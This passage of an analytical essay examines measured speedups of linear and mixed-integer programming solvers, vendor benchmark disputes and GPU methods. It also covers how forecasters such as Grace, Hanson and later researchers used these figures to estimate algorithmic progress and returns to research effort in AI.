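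MIPLIB 2010 tried to counter the bias toward solvable models by including 134, out of 361, that had no known optimum when the library appeared. Researchers can then track progress without a speedup ratio by counting how many models move from "open" to "easy", which MIPLIB defines as solvable within an hour on an ordinary PC. Of the 60 models in the 2003 edition, 22 were easy at the start and 41 were easy by the end of 2010. Five still had no proven optimum in 2022.

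### Vendors' figures and the public benchmarks

Gurobi currently advertises an 84-fold MIP speedup since version 1.1, or a doubling roughly every two and a half years. The company starts from 9,391 models and discards 1,044 on which its versions gave inconsistent answers and 2,355 that no version solved within 10,000 seconds. It then measures the speedup on the 3,370 models in its bracket for running times above 100 seconds, and scores them with PAR10.

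Excluding the easy and the unsolved models and using PAR10 all tend to raise the 84-fold speedup. If version 1.1 failed on half of the 3,370 models, PAR10 alone would nearly triple the result. In 2017 Bixby put Gurobi 7.0 at 43.2 times the speed of version 1.0, but his figure is a chained speedup on other models, while the 84 appears to compare the two versions directly. The ratio of the two figures, about two, therefore doesn't measure how much faster the solver has become since 2017.

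Part of Gurobi's 52-fold LP speedup since version 1.1 comes from no longer having to choose one method in advance, as does part of the gain under Bixby's best-of-three rule. By default, versions 1 to 4 ran only the dual simplex method, while later versions run several methods in parallel, in this test on an eight-core machine.

Outsiders now have less to check such claims against. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has published independent solver benchmarks since the late 1990s, and vendors have long used the results in advertising. In the talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, which he updated in March 2026, Mittelmann (2019) recounts how the main commercial solvers left the benchmarks. At the 2018 meeting of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, Gurobi claimed that his benchmark showed its solver to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51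 times faster than Xpress. The claim was based on 99 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 models, although only the full set is a valid benchmark. Gurobi apologized on the last day of the conference. IBM and FICO, which by then owned CPLEX and Xpress respectively, had their results removed, and Mittelmann took Gurobi's down as well.

Gurobi returned to some of the benchmarks in November 2019 and withdrew for good in August 2024. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that MindOpt withdrew that December. Gurobi said it withdrew because many of the test sets were too small and the administrators lacked the time to check solutions and detect over-tuning, especially by machine learning. The company had an obvious interest in the matter, but Mittelmann's own results give some support to its concern about tuning.

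He guards against tuning by shuffling the rows and columns of the MIPLIB models, which doesn't change the mathematical problem. In October 2025, Huawei's OptVerse, which he calls "the AI code", averaged 117 seconds on the shuffled set, and COPT averaged 133. When he reshuffled the models and ran the test again, COPT's average fell to 101 seconds and OptVerse's rose to 173. This is consistent with OptVerse having been tuned to the earlier ordering, but doesn't prove it. Reordering a model can change a solver's running time by chance, and newer versions of the programs may also have contributed.

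Mittelmann's talk also puts the "historic" MIP speedup at a trillion, without giving a starting year or mentioning hardware. Bixby's figures make it fairly clear that the trillion includes hardware. By 2017 he had an algorithmic speedup of about 1.3 million and an implied hardware speedup of about 4,300, which multiply to 5.6 billion. To reach a trillion from algorithms alone would require a further gain of about 770,000-fold since then. Even with hardware included, a trillion looks high. Extending Bixby's total to 2026 at the combined rate that Koch and colleagues measured gives about 125 billion, an eighth of Mittelmann's figure.

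### Linear programming on graphics processors

The newest development in LP solving is the use of graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of identical operations at once. The simplex and barrier methods are poorly suited to GPUs because both depend on factoring large, sparse matrices. Newer solvers use primal-dual hybrid gradient, a method that improves the solutions of the original problem and its dual together in many small steps. Each step takes little computation and mainly multiplies the constraint matrix by a list of numbers, which a GPU does well. According to Huang and colleagues, these solvers are less precise, typically stopping at an error tolerance of about one in ten thousand.

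Mittelmann (2025), in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, compared conventional and GPU codes on 65 LPs. The best conventional code, COPT on an Intel desktop chip, averaged 25.3 seconds. The best GPU code, a version of COPT on an Nvidia H100, averaged 21.2. The time limit was 15,000 seconds for the desktop chip and 1,000 for the GPU, but the GPU code failed on only one model, so the shorter limit can have changed its average by at most about 6%. By March 2026, Mittelmann had rerun the GPU test on the newer Nvidia B200, and the best average had dropped to 15.1 seconds.

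That is 1.7 times faster than the desktop result, with a far more powerful processor and newer software. At the pace Bixby measured before 2004, LP algorithms alone would have achieved the same speedup in about a year. The test also requires only a near-optimal point, whereas Bixby's barrier times included crossover to a corner. Adding that step raised COPT's desktop average from 25.3 to 38.5 seconds.

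GPUs help more on enormous models. On the B200, COPT solved an LP with 2.5 million constraints and 202.5 million variables in about 12 minutes, though the three other GPU codes in the test failed on it. Huang and colleagues report that one GPU code, cuPDLP-C, has clear advantages over simplex and barrier methods on extremely large LPs. Solution times for such models were also falling before GPUs were used. In 2009 CPLEX took 139 days to solve an LP with 29 million variables, and by the time of the 2022 study newer codes on an 88-core server took 16.5 hours.

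GPU methods have therefore ended the stagnation for some very large LPs that tolerate low precision, but not for LPs in general. They have so far helped little with branch-and-bound, where each branch needs different computations and the solver benefits from restarting at an exact corner.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. This means that the number of arithmetic steps has a polynomial bound that depends on the numbers of variables and constraints but not on how many digits the data contain. The result settles a long-standing question about the worst case, which is separate from how fast solvers run on the models people give them.

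## How Grace and later forecasters used the figures

Outside optimization, people mostly cite Bixby's figures for what they may imply about other algorithms, including those behind AI. Katja Grace brought them into AI forecasting with *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace expected the smartest minds to be software one day, and to improve as quickly as their algorithms could. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

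Grace reasoned that the history of algorithms might indicate how fast and how smoothly such a loop would run. She wrote that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Large jumps from single insights would make it more abrupt and help one group pull far ahead of the others. She gathered data on six areas: Boolean satisfiability, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (including MIP) and machine learning.

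Grace didn't expect past rates of progress to continue unchanged, since AI researchers might be more productive than human ones and would probably attract more investment. She wanted to find the relationship between research effort and results, but effort is hard to measure, so most of her data cover only results.

### What Grace took from Bixby

Grace worked from the slides of Bixby's May 2010 lecture in Montréal, not from his 2012 article. She mainly used a chart of the speedups between CPLEX versions 1.2 and 11.0 on 1,852 MIPs. She inferred from the details of the experiment that Bixby had run all the versions at one time on the same hardware, which the 2012 article confirms.

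Grace read the chart as speed doubling roughly every year. That is fair, since a 29,530-fold speedup in sixteen years is a doubling every 13 months. But she did not mention that the total depends on chaining. Lodi's direct comparison of the same two versions gave a 67.9-fold speedup, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

The lecture also contained the LP result, a 3,300-fold speedup from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. Grace could tell only that the period measured ended in 2004, but suggested that the hardware factor could indicate roughly how long it was. If machines double in speed every 18 months, a 1,600-fold gain takes about sixteen years, which puts the start in 1988, the year given in the 2012 article.

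Her other large LP speedup came from a 2009 talk by Martin Grötschel about a production-planning model. She calculated that solving the model became about 2 times faster each year from 1988 to 1997 and 2.1 times faster each year from 1997 to 2003. Those rates match Bixby's runs on his production-planning model. Grace also used Bixby's slides for the early versions of Gurobi. Nearly all of her evidence on linear optimization therefore goes back to Bixby, although it looks like several reports from two people.

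### The solver data and Grace's headline

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The solver measurements can be put in the same form by dividing the logarithm of the algorithmic speedup by the logarithm of the hardware speedup:

| Measurement | Algorithms | Hardware | Algorithmic gain relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, LP, 1988 to 2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 110% |
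| Bixby, MIP, 1991 to 2012 | 475,000 | 2,000 | 172% |
| Lodi, MIP, 1991 to 2007 | 67.9 | about 440 | 69% |
| Koch and colleagues, LP, about 2001 to 2020 | 9 | 20 | 73% |
| Koch and colleagues, MIP, about 2001 to 2020 | 50 | 20 | 131% |

Bixby's MIP result lies well above Grace's range. Grace read it as a doubling every year, which is also above the range because it is 150% of the rate of a hardware doubling every 18 months. The range better fits her evidence on chess, Go and physics simulations, where she attributed about half of all progress to hardware. Lodi's result falls inside the range, but it is a lower bound.

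Grace also found that improvements tend to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve over several years. MIP fits this pattern less well, since two CPLEX releases brought far larger gains than the rest. She noted that some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others.

Grace warned that MIP had drawn attention because it had improved so much, and she thought it very likely that somebody had picked the production-planning model to show a large speedup. She advised readers to consider authors' motives, to trust competitions more than retrospective tests, and to treat many estimates as optimistic. She also expected easily measured qualities such as speed to improve faster than vaguer ones that may matter more.

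Her data on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) support this caution. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Grace analyzed 190,074 running times from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 SAT competitions, which used fixed hardware, and found gains of 5 to 15% a year, or a doubling every 5 to 14 years. Retrospective surveys, whose authors chose the problems afterwards, showed much faster progress. Bixby's test was also retrospective, and his MIP speedup comes to about 90% a year. SAT and MIP are different problems, so the choice of test problems may not explain the whole gap between the two rates, but the contrast within SAT suggests that this choice can matter a great deal.

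At least one later summary kept her caveats. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the figure of 50 to 100% "with low confidence" and added that its staff had not recently examined the topic carefully themselves.

### Why algorithms and hardware might improve together

The economist Robin Hanson, who had read a draft of Grace's report, asked why hardware and algorithms should improve at similar rates when they are developed so differently. Large companies develop hardware through highly coordinated internal research, while many small teams develop algorithms and copy from one another. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* (2013), he considered several common causes and favored the idea that better hardware makes better algorithms possible. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that researchers can explore most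 of them only once computers are fast enough. He later added that people might already know better algorithms that are worth using only on larger machines.

If Hanson is right, a slowdown in hardware should slow progress in algorithms too. Progress should slow first for algorithms that run one step at a time, because parallel hardware was still improving quickly. Hanson also concluded that software that improves itself would have less prospect of huge gains, since it would still depend on better hardware. People often draw the opposite conclusion from these figures.

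Later measurements give him some support, since Koch and colleagues found much slower improvement in both hardware and algorithms than Bixby had. The two studies used different models and rules, so those differences may explain part of the apparent slowdown. Recent gains on very large LPs have also come from methods suited to parallel graphics processors, as he predicted.

The tenfold speedup in 1998 fits his account less well, because the cutting planes that produced it had already worked on 1980s computers. Faster machines may have made cutting planes more attractive, but the main obstacle seems to have been that vendors had not adopted them.

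### From solvers to algorithms in general

Thompson and his co-author Yash Sherry objected to generalizing from linear solvers alone. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of different methods for the same problem. For each family, they calculated how the number of steps in the worst case had fallen. For example, when the input size n is a million, a method that needs n log n steps is about 50,000 times faster than one that needs n².

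| Size of input | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Around half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Bixby's figure for MIP, an improvement of 90% a year, is far above the median even for the largest inputs, so a forecaster who treats it as typical will probably overestimate how fast an arbitrary algorithm will improve.

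However, the survey and Bixby's tests measure different things. Sherry and Thompson counted only improvements in the worst case, and they did not count a change from one exponential-time method to another. MIP solvers still take exponential time in the worst case, so the 29,530-fold speedup would count as zero under this rule. The survey is good evidence that progress varies enormously between problems, but it provides little evidence about how much careful engineering speeds up the cases users need to solve.

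### Neural networks

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied the fixed-task approach to AI. They measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark neural network from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have produced an 11-fold hardware gain over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about 158% as much as hardware, a ratio between those from Bixby's LP and MIP results.

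Later forecasters presented Bixby's MIP data as the closest precedent, adding his 2012 article to Grace's treatment. They plotted solver speed doubling every 13 months over 21 years and called the trend surprisingly consistent. They also warned that Bixby had a commercial incentive to show large gains, and said they knew of no related field with greater measured progress over the period.

Bixby's chained speedup can be too high as well as too low, so they were wrong to call the estimate conservative. They argued that the 30,000-second limit caps the times of old solvers that would have needed longer, which would make the estimate conservative if Bixby had compared total running times, as they describe.

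Hernandez and Brown suggested there might be an "algorithmic Moore's Law" for optimization problems that attract heavy investment. Training a neural network is such a problem, since it means adjusting the network's parameters to reduce its errors. They left the question open and noted that heavily funded problems may simply be the ones on which people are making progress.

### Returns to research effort

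More recent work uses solver data to estimate what Grace could not measure, the relationship between effort and progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from a standard equation in growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means further improvements become harder to find as the software gets better, and a larger λ means extra effort speeds up progress more. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

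This ratio matters for an intelligence explosion because, once AI systems do the research, better software means more research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the requirement keeps tripling, each doubling takes longer than the last. This corresponds to r below 1. If the next doubling takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up, which corresponds to r above 1.

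For linear programming, Erdil and his co-authors had one observation, the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues measured over about twenty years. They estimated effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of 1.51. Their preferred statistical method gives a median of 1.08, with a 90% interval from 0.245 to 3.095, so the data are compatible with either slowing or accelerating progress. Without any data, their assumptions implied a median of 1 and an interval from 0.027 to 37.5, so the solver result narrowed the range considerably but hardly changed the median.

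The value of r also depends heavily on the period. An r of 1.51 implies that the number of authors grew by about 7% a year. If it had also grown at that rate from 1988 to 2004, Bixby's 3,300-fold speedup would give an r of about 7. r would be close to zero for the years just after 2004, when he saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms. The number of authors is also a crude measure of effort, because small teams at a few companies wrote the solvers that Bixby tested, and most papers on linear programming probably had no effect on them.

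The SAT estimate is similarly sensitive. Erdil and colleagues assumed that SAT solvers doubled in speed every two years, which they inferred from another study's finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Dividing growth rates gives an r of 4.17. With the 5 to 15% a year that Grace found in competitions, the same calculation would give an r between about 0.6 and 1.7. Her data cover a shorter period, but the choice of source can determine whether r is above or below 1.

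Forecasters have used these estimates more widely than their precision warrants. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, bases a default value on a typical return of 1.25 across several software domains, taken from the 2024 survey, though it allows for wide uncertainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious. It lists linear programming among the domains where the median is above 1 but not significantly so, and calls the evidence for runaway software progress inconclusive.

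By 2026 forecasters had more direct evidence. The main argument of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research and does not use solver measurements.

### Whether the figures carry over to AI

The argument for using the solver record is that its measurements are good. They cover decades, the task stays the same, a model's optimal value does not depend on the program that finds it, and testers can separate the effect of hardware from that of software. Few measurements of AI progress have all these qualities.

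Bixby's figures have also been reasonably good as a forecast. Someone who assumed in 2012 that algorithms would contribute somewhat more than hardware to AI progress, as they had to solver speedups, would have been about right for image classification.

For language models, the same forecast would have been too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year, excluding hardware gains. At that rate, efficiency doubles every seven months. The estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period, so the study pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lengthens the doubling time to nine months. Even the pooled rate is about 2.7 times that of hardware doubling every two years.

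Returns to research effort seem to differ less between language models and linear programming than rates of improvement do. For language models, the study estimates growth of 0.86 in research staff and 0.92 in efficiency on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is about 1.07. The ratio for linear programming is 1.51, although efficiency there grew only about an eighth as fast. Language models might therefore have improved faster mainly because research effort grew faster. But the method is rough. For computer chess, where better data were available, it gave a ratio of 2.4, while a more careful estimate gave 0.83.

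Solvers may also be a poor model for AI. The simplex method was about forty years old when Bixby's record began, and developers were refining programs for one precisely defined kind of problem. AI researchers are still changing their basic methods and want systems that can handle many kinds of task. A young field may have more easy gains left, in which case the solver figures would underestimate progress in AI, or it may depend on new ideas that arrive less regularly.

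The 1998 jump complicates the comparison further because it reflects how quickly a company can use a backlog of theory more than how quickly researchers produce ideas. Automated researchers might work through such a backlog much faster than people did, but that would be a one-time gain unless they also added new ideas to it. AI research may also be limited by other factors that Chan and colleagues list, including computing power for experiments, training data, long training runs and tasks that resist automation. How tight those limits would be cannot be estimated from a record of solver speedups.

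AI progress lets computers do new things, as well as do existing things with less computation. Solver progress is partly similar, since the benchmark included 149 models that no old solver finished within a day. Hernandez and Brown argue that the gains behind a new capability are often larger than the efficiency gains that follow. They estimate that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation. Their 44-fold figure excludes such gains because it starts from a level of accuracy that AlexNet had already reached.
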